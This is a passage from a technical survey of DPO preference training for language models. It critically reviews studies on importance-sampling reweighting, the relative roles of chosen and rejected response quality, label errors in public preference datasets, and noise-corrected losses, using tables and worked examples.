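Fresh pairs can also become too alike. In the mathematics runs with refreshes, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions fell sharply, meaning its output became less varied. Adding a loss term to keep entropy up did not reliably work. If the sampled solutions to a problem are all correct or all wrong, they form no pair, so training skips the problem. This happened to roughly half of the NuminaMath problems in each batch. Skipping problems wastes computation, but it also keeps near-ties out of the data.

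Chat training has no such safeguard, because the best and worst of several responses always form a pair, even when their scores are close. Entropy fell less on chat, so the danger may have been smaller in this experiment. Over a longer run, a policy whose responses converge would train on pairs too close to carry much information.

### Reweighting the fixed responses

Importance sampling can imitate fresh sampling without generating new responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, used it to reduce over-optimisation late in offline training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts and used a reward model instead of human judges. When β was only 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30% to 40% of the data. The policy then kept moving away from the reference model while its summaries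 got worse.

Their explanation starts from the shape of the DPO loss. Write ρ for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. Near the start of training, where ρ is close to zero, the loss is approximately

0.69 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term rewards the policy for separating the two responses, and the last term limits that separation. If the responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of ρ² is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the last term acts like the KL penalty in RLHF. If they come from the reference model, this is true only while the policy stays close to that model. Once the policy moves further away, the last term can lower the probability of both responses and shift probability to text outside the dataset.

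Importance sampling corrects for responses that came from the wrong distribution. Suppose the reference model gives response A 80% of the time and response B 20%, but the policy now does the reverse. Giving each A in the dataset a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each B a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 makes their total weights match the policy's probabilities. For a preference pair, Nguyen and colleagues multiply the DPO loss by the weights of both responses:

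w = [ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] · [ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ]

These weights can become very large. If the policy makes every token of two 200-token responses 2% more probable, each ratio is about 52 and w is about 2,750. A few such pairs would dominate training, so Nguyen and colleagues cap w. A low cap keeps training stable but makes the weighted data a less accurate substitute for fresh samples. In their tests, the best cap was about 2.7.

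With this weighting, the win rate kept rising or levelled off when plain DPO's declined, and the policy stayed much closer to the reference model. The existing method χ-PO also avoided the worst of the decline at β = 0.01, but its win rate was lower. The gains on standard benchmarks were small. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 71.1% with DPO to 74.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, it rose from 5.8% to 6.3%, below χ-PO's 6.9%.

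Much of the protection seems to come from stopping training on some pairs early. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ratios fell as training went on, which shrank the updates. In the earlier example of displacement, the log-ratios were −10 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one. The weight for that pair is e^(−25), about one hundred-billionth, so the pair has practically dropped out of training. Plain DPO would still train on it with a gradient weight of 0.38.

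The formula also assumes that the reference model wrote the responses. Other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, so the correct denominator would be the probability each response had under the model that wrote it, which developers usually can't obtain. Nguyen and colleagues used UltraFeedback for two of their benchmarks, so there w measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

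No weighting can correct for a response that is missing from the data. In the earlier coverage example, one policy moved almost entirely to the missing response C, and A and B fell from 50% to 1% each. Both ratios are now 0.02, and w is 0.0004. The pair barely affects training, and nothing moves the policy back from C. Nguyen and colleagues consider this an advantage because the method stops updating the policy where it has no data. But if C is a bad response, the policy will keep giving it until someone samples it and has it judged.

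## Varying the quality of chosen and rejected responses separately

In the MixDPO experiments, the pairs with the widest score gaps also had the best chosen responses, so the experiments could not show whether a wide gap itself helps. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They concluded that the quality of the chosen response largely determines how good the trained policy is, and that the quality of the rejected response matters much less. Their experiments support this conclusion better than their theory does.

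### Five tiers of responses

Pan and colleagues started with the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama-3.1-8B. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. For each prompt, they gathered responses from several sources, scored them with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, and kept five, which they labelled best, high, medium, low and worst. They trained with DPO for two passes at β = 0.1 and averaged results over three random seeds.

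The table shows the results for UltraFeedback, with each tier's average reward score in brackets. MMLU tests academic knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, IFEval tests whether it follows precise instructions such as word limits, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MMLU | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K |
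|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 46.8 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Low (−4.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 25.8 | 61.4 | 56.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Medium (−4.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 26.7 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| High (−3.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 30.9 | 63.7 | 61.3 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Best (−0.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 36.5 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best (−0.9) | Low (−4.9) | 34.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
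| Best (−0.9) | Medium (−4.2) | 34.2 | 63.3 | 59.4 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Best (−0.9) | High (−3.2) | 33.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 | 76.0 | 79.0 |

Raising the chosen tier from low to best added 10.7 points to the length-controlled win rate. Varying the rejected tier moved it by only 2.9 points, between 33.6% and 36.5%. A one-point change in reward score changed the win rate by about 2.7 points on the chosen side and 0.5 on the rejected side. These effects would be equal if only the score gap mattered, because raising the chosen score by a point widens the gap as much as lowering the rejected score by a point.

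On the UltraFeedback prompts, the quality of the rejected responses had a fairly consistent effect, though a smaller one than the quality of the chosen responses. Better chosen responses raised the score at every step on three of the five benchmarks, and worse rejected responses also did so on three (the win rate, MMLU and IFEval). The contrast is therefore less clear than Pan and colleagues suggest when they describe scores rising universally as the chosen responses improve, with no consistent trend for the rejected ones.

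On Open Assistant 2, the win rate rose from 15.2% with low-tier chosen responses to 20.9% with the best ones, and stayed between 19.2% and 20.9% when only the rejected tier changed. But every version of the dataset lowered the IFEval score below its starting value of 74.3. The score fell to 66.5 with low-tier chosen responses and was at most 72.7 with the best ones.

"Quality" in these experiments means the score of a single reward model. AlpacaEval 2 is also judged by a language model, and if both models score some style of answer highly, training on high-scoring responses will raise the win rate whether or not the answers are better in other ways. Scores on benchmarks with fixed correct answers rose much less between the low and best chosen tiers, by 3.4 points on MMLU and 1.1 on GSM8K. Pan and colleagues defend the reward model with a comparison on 10,000 prompts where it and a language-model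 judge ranked the responses differently. Policies trained on the reward model's rankings performed better. This is a reason to prefer it as a labeller, but it doesn't make its scores an independent measure of quality.

Some of the same researchers had tested higher-quality chosen responses on the same SFT model in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They replaced UltraFeedback's chosen responses with the model's own highest-scoring samples. The resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs, and 58.6% after a second round. The new chosen responses were also on-policy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of quality.

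### Changing the gap without changing the chosen responses

In a further test on UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues compared six datasets. Four combined good or weak chosen responses with a wide or narrow gap. The other two kept the good chosen responses but used rejected responses from another dataset.

| Dataset | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
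| Good chosen, wide gap | −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| The same chosen responses, narrower gap | −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Good chosen, narrow gap | −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| The same chosen responses, wider gap | −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Weak chosen, wide gap | −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Weak chosen, narrow gap | −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Pan and colleagues compared datasets with similar gaps and found that better chosen responses added 8.7 points when the gaps were wide and 7.1 when they were narrow. Widening the gap added 4.6 points when the chosen responses were good and 3.0 when they were weak. In this second pair of comparisons, the wide-gap datasets also had better chosen responses, by 0.58 points of reward score in one case and 1.44 in the other, although the paper describes chosen quality as constant.

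When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. The dataset that scored 31.6% also splits the earlier 4.6-point difference into two parts. It differs from the 33.0% dataset only in its rejected responses and from the 28.4% dataset only in its chosen ones. About 1.4 of the 4.6 points therefore came from the rejected responses and 3.2 from the chosen ones.

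Even the differences of 0.8 and 1.4 points could be noise. A win rate of 30% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points in a single run, and Pan and colleagues report no error bars. Using the same prompts for every model makes comparisons somewhat more precise, and the larger effects of chosen quality are much larger than this error.

The test provides little evidence about near-ties, because its narrowest average gap was 1.34. On the Bradley-Terry scale, people would prefer the better response about 79% of the time at that gap. But the result suggests that much of the advantage of wide-gap pairs in the MixDPO experiments came from the higher quality of their chosen responses.

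Very poor rejected responses may have a different effect. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sorted each prompt's sampled responses into seven categories by their position in the reward distribution, and built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of categories. It found that the position of the rejected response was critical, and that results were best when its reward was about two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five random responses is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The two results may differ partly because Pan and colleagues rarely used rejected responses as far as two standard deviations below the mean.

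Developers can apply both criteria at once. For LLM-jp-4's helpfulness data, its developers kept a prompt only if the best response scored above 6 and the worst scored at least 2 points lower (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) extends the argument to prompts. Poorly written prompts seldom produce excellent responses, so even the best of many samples may make a weak chosen response.

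### The optimal policy as a ratio

Pan and colleagues explain their results with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Write π_w(y|x) for the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and π_l(y|x) for the distribution of rejected ones. If the dataset draws the two responses in each pair independently from these distributions, the optimal policy is

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [ π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) ]^(1/β)

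The formula follows from counting pairs. Pairs in which A beats B occur in proportion to π_w(A) · π_l(B), and pairs in which B beats A in proportion to π_w(B) · π_l(A). DPO's loss on these pairs is lowest when the implicit reward gap between A and B equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Those odds equal π_w/π_l for A divided by π_w/π_l for B, so each response's implicit reward is the logarithm of its own ratio plus a constant. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives the formula.

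The table shows an example with three responses, where A is the best and C the worst. The rejected responses have the same distribution as the reference model's output.

| | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected | Ratio | Policy, β = 1 | Policy, β = 0.5 | Policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 3 | 60% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1 | 30% | 14% | under 0.1% |
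| C | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 10% | 1% | close to 0% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses exactly. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that a policy cannot be much better than its chosen responses. But at β = 0.1, the value in their experiments, the policy gives A almost every time, although A makes up only 60% of the chosen responses. Its responses are then better on average than the chosen ones, because it concentrates on the response that wins most often relative to how often it loses.

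The formula doesn't give the chosen responses a larger role than the rejected ones, because both distributions have the same exponent. Suppose the chosen responses stayed the same but the rejected responses were 50% A, 10% B and 40% C. The ratios would be 1.2, 3 and 0.25. At β = 1 the policy would give B 71% of the time and A only 19%, so changing only the rejected responses reverses the order of the two best.

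Pan and colleagues argue more narrowly that switching between two sets of rejected responses hardly changes the policy if the sets differ only among answers that are rarely chosen, because those answers have low ratios in both cases. Replacing a bad rejected response with a terrible one therefore has little effect, but using many good responses as rejected ones lowers the ratio of answers that the policy should give.

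Independence is also a strong assumption. Pan and colleagues say that the formula holds whether or not preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. But under independence the labels always fit such a model, with rewards equal to log(π_w/π_l), although these need not be people's true rewards. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, give a version for two responses that does not require independent draws:

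π_DPO(A) / π_DPO(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ]^(1/β)

With a preference of 55% and β = 0.1, the last factor is about 7.4. A single policy can satisfy this equation for every pair only if the preferences are consistent with one another and the network is flexible enough.

Most datasets have only one pair for each prompt, in which case neither formula gives a usable answer. The chosen response never appears as a rejected one, so its ratio is infinite, and the ratio for every response outside the pair is 0/0. What the policy learns about those responses depends on how the network generalises across prompts, which neither formula includes.

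### A good response that appears in no pair

Pan and colleagues also claim, in a theorem about coverage, that a training step doesn't change the probability of a response that appears in no pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* makes the same claim. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO cannot promote a good response missing from the data.

The claim is false even for a model with no shared parameters. Suppose a policy chooses among three responses, A, B and C, each with its own logit. The logits start equal, and in the only training pair, A is chosen and B is rejected. DPO raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. The table uses two steps of size 1.

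| Step | Logits of A, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 1, −1, 0 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| 2 | 2, −2, 0 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |

C loses almost two-thirds of its probability because the three probabilities have to sum to one. The proof does not account for this because it assumes each response's log-probability can stay fixed while the others change.

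It also drops terms of second order in the step size, and from an exactly equal start the first change in C is of that order. This doesn't rescue the claim. If a small step changes the logits of A and B by +δ and −δ, C's log-probability changes by approximately

−δ · ( π(A) − π(B) )

To first order, a third response C loses probability when the chosen response A is more likely than the rejected response B, and gains probability when B is more likely than A. For example, with A at 10%, B at 60% and C at 30%, a step with δ = 0.1 raises C to about 31.5%.

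Because responses share the model's parameters, training on one pair can also change the probability of responses outside it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that after one step on a single pair, the probability of most other responses barely changed, but one similar in meaning to the chosen response became noticeably more likely. *Rethinking DPO* reports that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses declined steadily while a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, so responses outside the pairs must have gained probability.

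A weaker version of the coverage argument still holds. Training can raise or lower the probability of responses missing from the data, but no comparison directly ranks a good missing response above a bad one.

*Rethinking DPO* addresses this drift by limiting the influence of the rejected response. Its Bounded-DPO method replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. With equal shares, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference model's probability. At β = 0.1, reducing the policy's probability for the rejected response to zero then widens the gap by only 0.07, and any further reduction in the loss must come from raising the probability of the chosen response. The combined probability of the two responses stayed high under this method. IFEval rose from 72.7 with DPO to 74.3 on Qwen2.5-7B, and GSM8K accuracy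 rose from 27.5% to 30.0% on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with one run for each setting.

These results are compatible with the tier experiments. A rejected response can strongly affect how training redistributes probability, even if replacing it with a somewhat better or worse one makes little difference.

### When DPO becomes imitation

Pan and colleagues then consider a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the policy generates a new rejected response for every update. They assume the chosen response is better, so no judge compares the two. They prove that this is approximately SFT on the chosen responses.

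The argument begins with the gradient weight, σ(−gap). If β is small, implicit reward gaps stay near zero and every pair has a weight of about 0.5. The average update then raises the log-probability of the chosen responses and lowers that of the policy's own samples, with equal strength. But the second part averages to zero:

sum over y of π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x) = sum over y of ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

Suppose the policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. Raising A's logit by a small amount δ increases A's log-probability by 0.2δ and reduces B's by 0.8δ. Over the policy's samples, the average change is 0.8 × 0.2δ − 0.2 × 0.8δ = 0. Pushing down the policy's own samples with equal weight therefore has no average effect on A's logit. What remains is approximately the gradient of

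(β/2) · [ SFT loss + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The KL term comes from the small differences in weight between pairs. At β = 0.1, it counts for a twentieth as much as the SFT loss.

The approximation fails once the policy has clearly separated the two responses. If the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 20, the gap at β = 0.1 is 2 and the weight is 0.12. Weights then differ from pair to pair, so the gradient contributions from the policy's samples no longer cancel.

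To test the prediction, Pan and colleagues trained the Tülu model both ways on the best-tier responses.

| Prompts | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MMLU | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant 2 | SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 46.9 | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2 | DPO, fresh rejected responses | 19.0 | 60.6 | 47.5 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| UltraFeedback | SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 74.1 | 79.5 |
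| UltraFeedback | DPO, fresh rejected responses | 37.6 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 79.7 |

The scores match closely, as the theory predicts. DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons, by at most 1.8 points, so the rejected responses may still have contributed a little.

In the tier experiment, offline DPO with the best and worst UltraFeedback responses reached a win rate of 36.5%, less than a point above SFT on the best responses alone. Imitation therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement on this benchmark. But offline DPO scored 3.2 points higher than SFT on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA, so contrasting good responses with bad ones did improve those scores.

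SFT does not always work this well. Training on UltraFeedback's chosen responses failed badly in the MixDPO experiments, which used a different starting model and different responses. The Tülu result therefore does not show how much of DPO's benefit SFT can provide in general.

Pan and colleagues infer that the fixed responses limit how well the policy can perform. This inference is reasonable for their simplified online method, which pulls the policy towards the fixed responses even after the policy's own responses have become better. But it doesn't apply to DPO in general, since weak responses have improved stronger models in other experiments.

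### Mixing in responses from the model

In the last experiment, Pan and colleagues replaced 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs containing a response from the SFT model. For each selected prompt, the SFT model generated eight responses and the reward model picked the best. The researchers created these pairs once, before training.

| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
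|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tier | 0% | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best tier | 10% | 39.4 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| Best tier | 20% | 39.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 |
| Medium tier | 0% | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Medium tier | 10% | 27.7 | 56.2 | 80.0 |
| Medium tier | 20% | 27.4 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

With the best chosen responses, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate by 4.9 points, and doubling that share gave no further gain. With medium-tier chosen responses, the gain was at most 1.0 point. TruthfulQA fell by about two points in both cases. Pan and colleagues report a gain of 1.9 points for the medium tier, but their baseline repeats the scores of the model trained on low-tier chosen responses. The table uses the medium-tier baseline from the main experiment, and the smaller gain strengthens their conclusion that on-policy data does not make up for weak chosen responses.

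The gain of 4.9 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that rejected responses matter little. Pan and colleagues describe the added responses as rejected ones, and report the same average chosen score with and without them. If only the rejected responses changed, replacing a tenth of them with the model's own raised the win rate more than moving all of them from the high tier to the worst. The source of a rejected response would then matter more than its quality. This would fit Google DeepMind's finding that offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair resembled the starting policy's output.

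However, when the model's best sample scores higher than the original chosen response, their printed algorithm makes the sample the chosen response and the original the rejected one. Part of the gain could therefore come from better chosen responses, and the published results don't show how often this swap occurred.

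## Errors in public preference datasets

Pan and colleagues labelled their pairs with a reward model's scores, so the chosen response always had the higher score. Labels in public datasets come from GPT-4, human ratings or older datasets, and some mark the worse response as chosen. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five widely used datasets with one reward model. In four of them, the reward model scored the rejected response higher in 20% to 30% of pairs, though some of these mismatches may be the reward model's mistakes rather than labelling errors.

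### Five datasets and one reward model

| Dataset | Size | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | several earlier datasets, including UltraFeedback |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | several earlier datasets, filtered for high-scoring chosen responses |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4's scores |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | human ratings on five qualities |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | working code against the same code with bugs inserted |

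Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rated each prompt's quality and difficulty and assigned it to one of 12 task types. FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then scored both responses. Djuhera and colleagues say a pair has reward coherence if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. About 70% to 80% of pairs met this condition in every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, where the share was higher. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the worse response is easier to recognise in code because it may have a syntax error or a missing feature.

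### How many of the disputed labels are wrong

When the reward model disagrees with a label, one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, the disagreement rate and the reward model's accuracy together determine the share of wrong labels. The table assumes that the model and the labels disagree on 25% of pairs.

| Reward model's accuracy | Wrong labels in the dataset | Disputed labels that are wrong |
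|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 8% | 27% |
| 85% | 14% | 49% |
| 90% | 19% | 68% |
| 100% | 25% | 100% |

Disagreement on a quarter of the pairs can occur even if a dataset contains no errors. Djuhera and colleagues treat the 66% to 71% accuracy of UltraFeedback's own reward model as a sign of noisy labels. But a reward model with that accuracy would disagree with 29% to 34% of the labels even if all of them were right. They also cite agreement of only 59% to 68% between UltraFeedback's labels and human judges. Some of that disagreement must come from pairs so close that neither answer is clearly wrong.

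The errors are probably not independent either. FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback, so it may have learned some of GPT-4's mistakes and would then fail to flag them. Djuhera and colleagues also scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, from Skywork, and got similar distributions of score differences. This doesn't show that the two models flag the same labels as wrong, because they could produce similar distributions while flagging different pairs.

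In HelpSteer2, some of the disagreement may come from how the audit made its preference pairs. The human annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, and Djuhera and colleagues averaged these ratings to make the pairs. A wordy, complicated answer can have the higher average without being the one people would choose.

### Removing the disputed pairs

Djuhera and colleagues ran DPO on each dataset with and without the disputed pairs, starting from SFT versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and code.

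| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, disputed pairs removed | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, disputed pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

The average rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though the models trained on less data. This is good evidence that the disputed pairs were poor training data, but weaker evidence that their labels were wrong, because the filter also removes many near-ties and probably pairs with weak chosen responses. Training on the disputed pairs with their labels reversed would have been a more direct test, since it should help if the original labels were wrong.

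The distinction matters for Code-Preference-Pairs, whose creators inserted the bugs and so usually knew which response was better. Removing the disputed pairs still raised the average score, but it lowered both models' scores on both code benchmarks by up to 0.4 points, which could be noise. Since few of the labels were probably wrong, removing wrong labels can hardly explain the higher average.

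A test on a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, helps to rule out the width of the score gap as the explanation. Removing disputed pairs raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen, but keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps, about 40% of the data, lowered it by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen.

### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five datasets into a new one, UltraMix. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt, a difficulty above "very easy" and a label that matched FsfairX's ranking. They then dropped the 25% of remaining pairs in each dataset whose chosen responses scored lowest (80% for Code-Preference-Pairs) and removed duplicate prompts, which left 170,000 pairs. They later added about 17,000 pairs, mainly for mathematics and code, and 3,000 for information seeking and reasoning.

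The final UltraMix dataset has 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from TuluDPO, and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. Training Llama on UltraMix took 8 hours instead of 11 on the same hardware.

| Starting model | Before DPO | TuluDPO | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| Apertus-8B | 44.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.0 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 46.6 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
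| Instella-3B | 43.5 | 45.6 | 46.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 34.0 | 35.3 | 36.6 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33.3 | 37.6 | 38.7 |

UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Some of this advantage may come from tuning to the benchmarks. The first version, with 170,000 pairs, beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen, and did worse on code and instruction following. Djuhera and colleagues chose the pairs they added later to fix those weaknesses, then evaluated the result on the same benchmarks. Removing the disputed pairs from TuluDPO worked at least as well as the first version of UltraMix.

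The last 3,000 pairs are credited with improvements across all the benchmarks, but other parts of the dataset changed at the same step. By the published percentages, the number of pairs from TuluDPO grew by about 12,000, while the number from UltraFeedback fell by about 9,000. The two datasets share many prompts, so removing duplicates may have replaced UltraFeedback's version of some pairs with TuluDPO's.

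When Djuhera and colleagues built the mixture using only the filter for agreement with the reward model, Llama averaged 51.7, below the 54.0 it reached on unfiltered TuluDPO. With all the other filters but not that one, it averaged 52.9. The full recipe therefore depended on combining filters, and the mix of tasks probably mattered as much as the accuracy of the labels.

### What a wrong label does in DPO

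A wrong label reverses the update for that pair. It starts with the same gradient weight as a correct label. The weights start to differ once the policy has learned from other pairs which kind of response is better.

When the implicit reward gap is measured in the direction of the label, a gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.12, a gap of 0 gives 0.50, and a gap of −2 gives 0.88. The weight approaches its maximum of one as the policy's implicit rewards contradict the label more strongly. If the policy has reached a gap of 2 in the correct direction on a group of similar pairs, each wrongly labelled pair in the group has about seven times the weight of a correctly labelled one. If one label in ten is wrong, the wrong labels account for 45% of the group's total weight.

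Correct labels on similar pairs can limit this effect, but not if the model memorises each pair separately. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) analyses the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability freely. DPO's loss then approaches its minimum only as the probability of every rejected response goes to zero, including better responses that were wrongly labelled as rejected. A larger β slows this decline, but the probabilities still approach zero.

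### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

Suppose that every label has the same chance ε of being flipped. Write ℓ(g) = −log σ(g) for the DPO loss at an implicit reward gap g in the correct direction. A flipped label changes the loss to ℓ(−g). The aim is to find a corrected loss L whose average over correct and flipped labels equals the loss on clean data:

(1 − ε) · L(g) + ε · L(−g) = ℓ(g)

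The same must hold with the two responses exchanged:

(1 − ε) · L(−g) + ε · L(g) = ℓ(−g)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes L(−g) and gives

L(g) = [ (1 − ε) · ℓ(g) − ε · ℓ(−g) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The conservative loss, a simpler alternative, is the same as the label smoothing that Xu and colleagues tried. It averages the losses for the two possible labels, (1 − ε) · ℓ(g) + ε · ℓ(−g). Differentiating shows that it subtracts ε from DPO's gradient weight, while the corrected loss adds ε / (1 − 2ε). The table uses an error rate of 25%.

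| Gap in the label's direction | DPO | Conservative loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1.38 |

Neither the conservative loss nor the corrected loss identifies the wrong labels, because each changes the weight by the same amount on every pair. The corrected loss helps only on average. If 90% of people prefer response A to response B and 25% of the labels are then flipped, 70% of the labels favour A. Over many such pairs, DPO settles at a gap of 0.85 and the conservative loss at 0.41, while the corrected loss recovers the right value, 2.2.

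If the model can memorise individual pairs, the corrected loss makes overfitting worse. With ε = 25%, its gradient weight never falls below 0.5, so it keeps widening every gap, including those with wrong labels. The conservative loss stops widening a gap once it reaches 1.1.

The correction also requires the right error rate. If only 10% of the labels in the example are flipped, A wins 82% of them. A developer who assumes 25% then implicitly estimates the true preference at (0.82 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 114%, so no finite gap minimises the loss. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) criticises methods that rely on such strong assumptions about noise, and cites a 2024 method by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan as one that assumes a known flip rate. In the audit, disagreement was less common for code than for the other datasets, so a single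 rate for a whole mixture would be too high for some pairs and too low for others.

### DPO and PPO on data of mixed quality

Training with a separate reward model may be less sensitive to poor data. Early work compared whole datasets. According to Djuhera and colleagues, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that synthetic preference data worked better than human-annotated data, and that separate ratings for several qualities worked better than one overall label.

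In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with PPO, using prompts from AlpacaFarm and a policy with 160 million parameters. For the high-quality dataset, the policy generated 16 responses to each prompt. A large reward model, standing in for human judges, picked the best as the chosen response, and the rejected response was drawn at random from the other 15. For the low-quality dataset, the policy generated two responses to each prompt, and the better one became the chosen response. A mixed dataset took half its pairs from each.

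DPO produced a worse policy from the mixed data than from the high-quality data. PPO, using a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on the same pairs, did about equally well on both, but its overall performance was only comparable to DPO's.

All the labels in this test agreed with the large reward model, so the result concerns weak responses rather than wrong labels. Weak responses may affect PPO less because its policy learns from new responses that it generates itself, whereas DPO directly raises the probability of a weak chosen response relative to the rejected one. The comparison covers five runs of one very small policy, and Morimura and colleagues did not repeat it with a larger one.

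Filtered DPO reintroduces a reward model to check the data. Before each training pass, the policy writes a new response to every prompt. If the reward model scores the new response above the chosen one, the method drops the pair because the chosen response is no longer a useful example to follow. With a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, filtered DPO on the mixed-quality data matched ordinary DPO on the high-quality data.

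Filtered DPO was also tested with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on Anthropic's dialogue data, with three-quarters of the responses replaced by the SFT model's own. It raised the win rate against the SFT model from 54% to 63% for helpfulness and from 89% to 94% for harmlessness, with GPT-4o as the judge. In a small blind test, human annotators preferred its responses to DPO's in 66% of comparisons for helpfulness and 60% for harmlessness. But the filter repeats the reward model's errors on every pass, so weak responses that the reward model overrates stay in the dataset, and their share grows as the filter removes other pairs.

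### When the annotators change

Labels can accurately record one group's preferences and still be wrong for the people who later use the model. Such errors are systematic, so more data from the same group does not remove them.

Fisch and colleagues address this problem by replacing the labels with a reward model's scores. In reward-model distillation, the loss for one pair is

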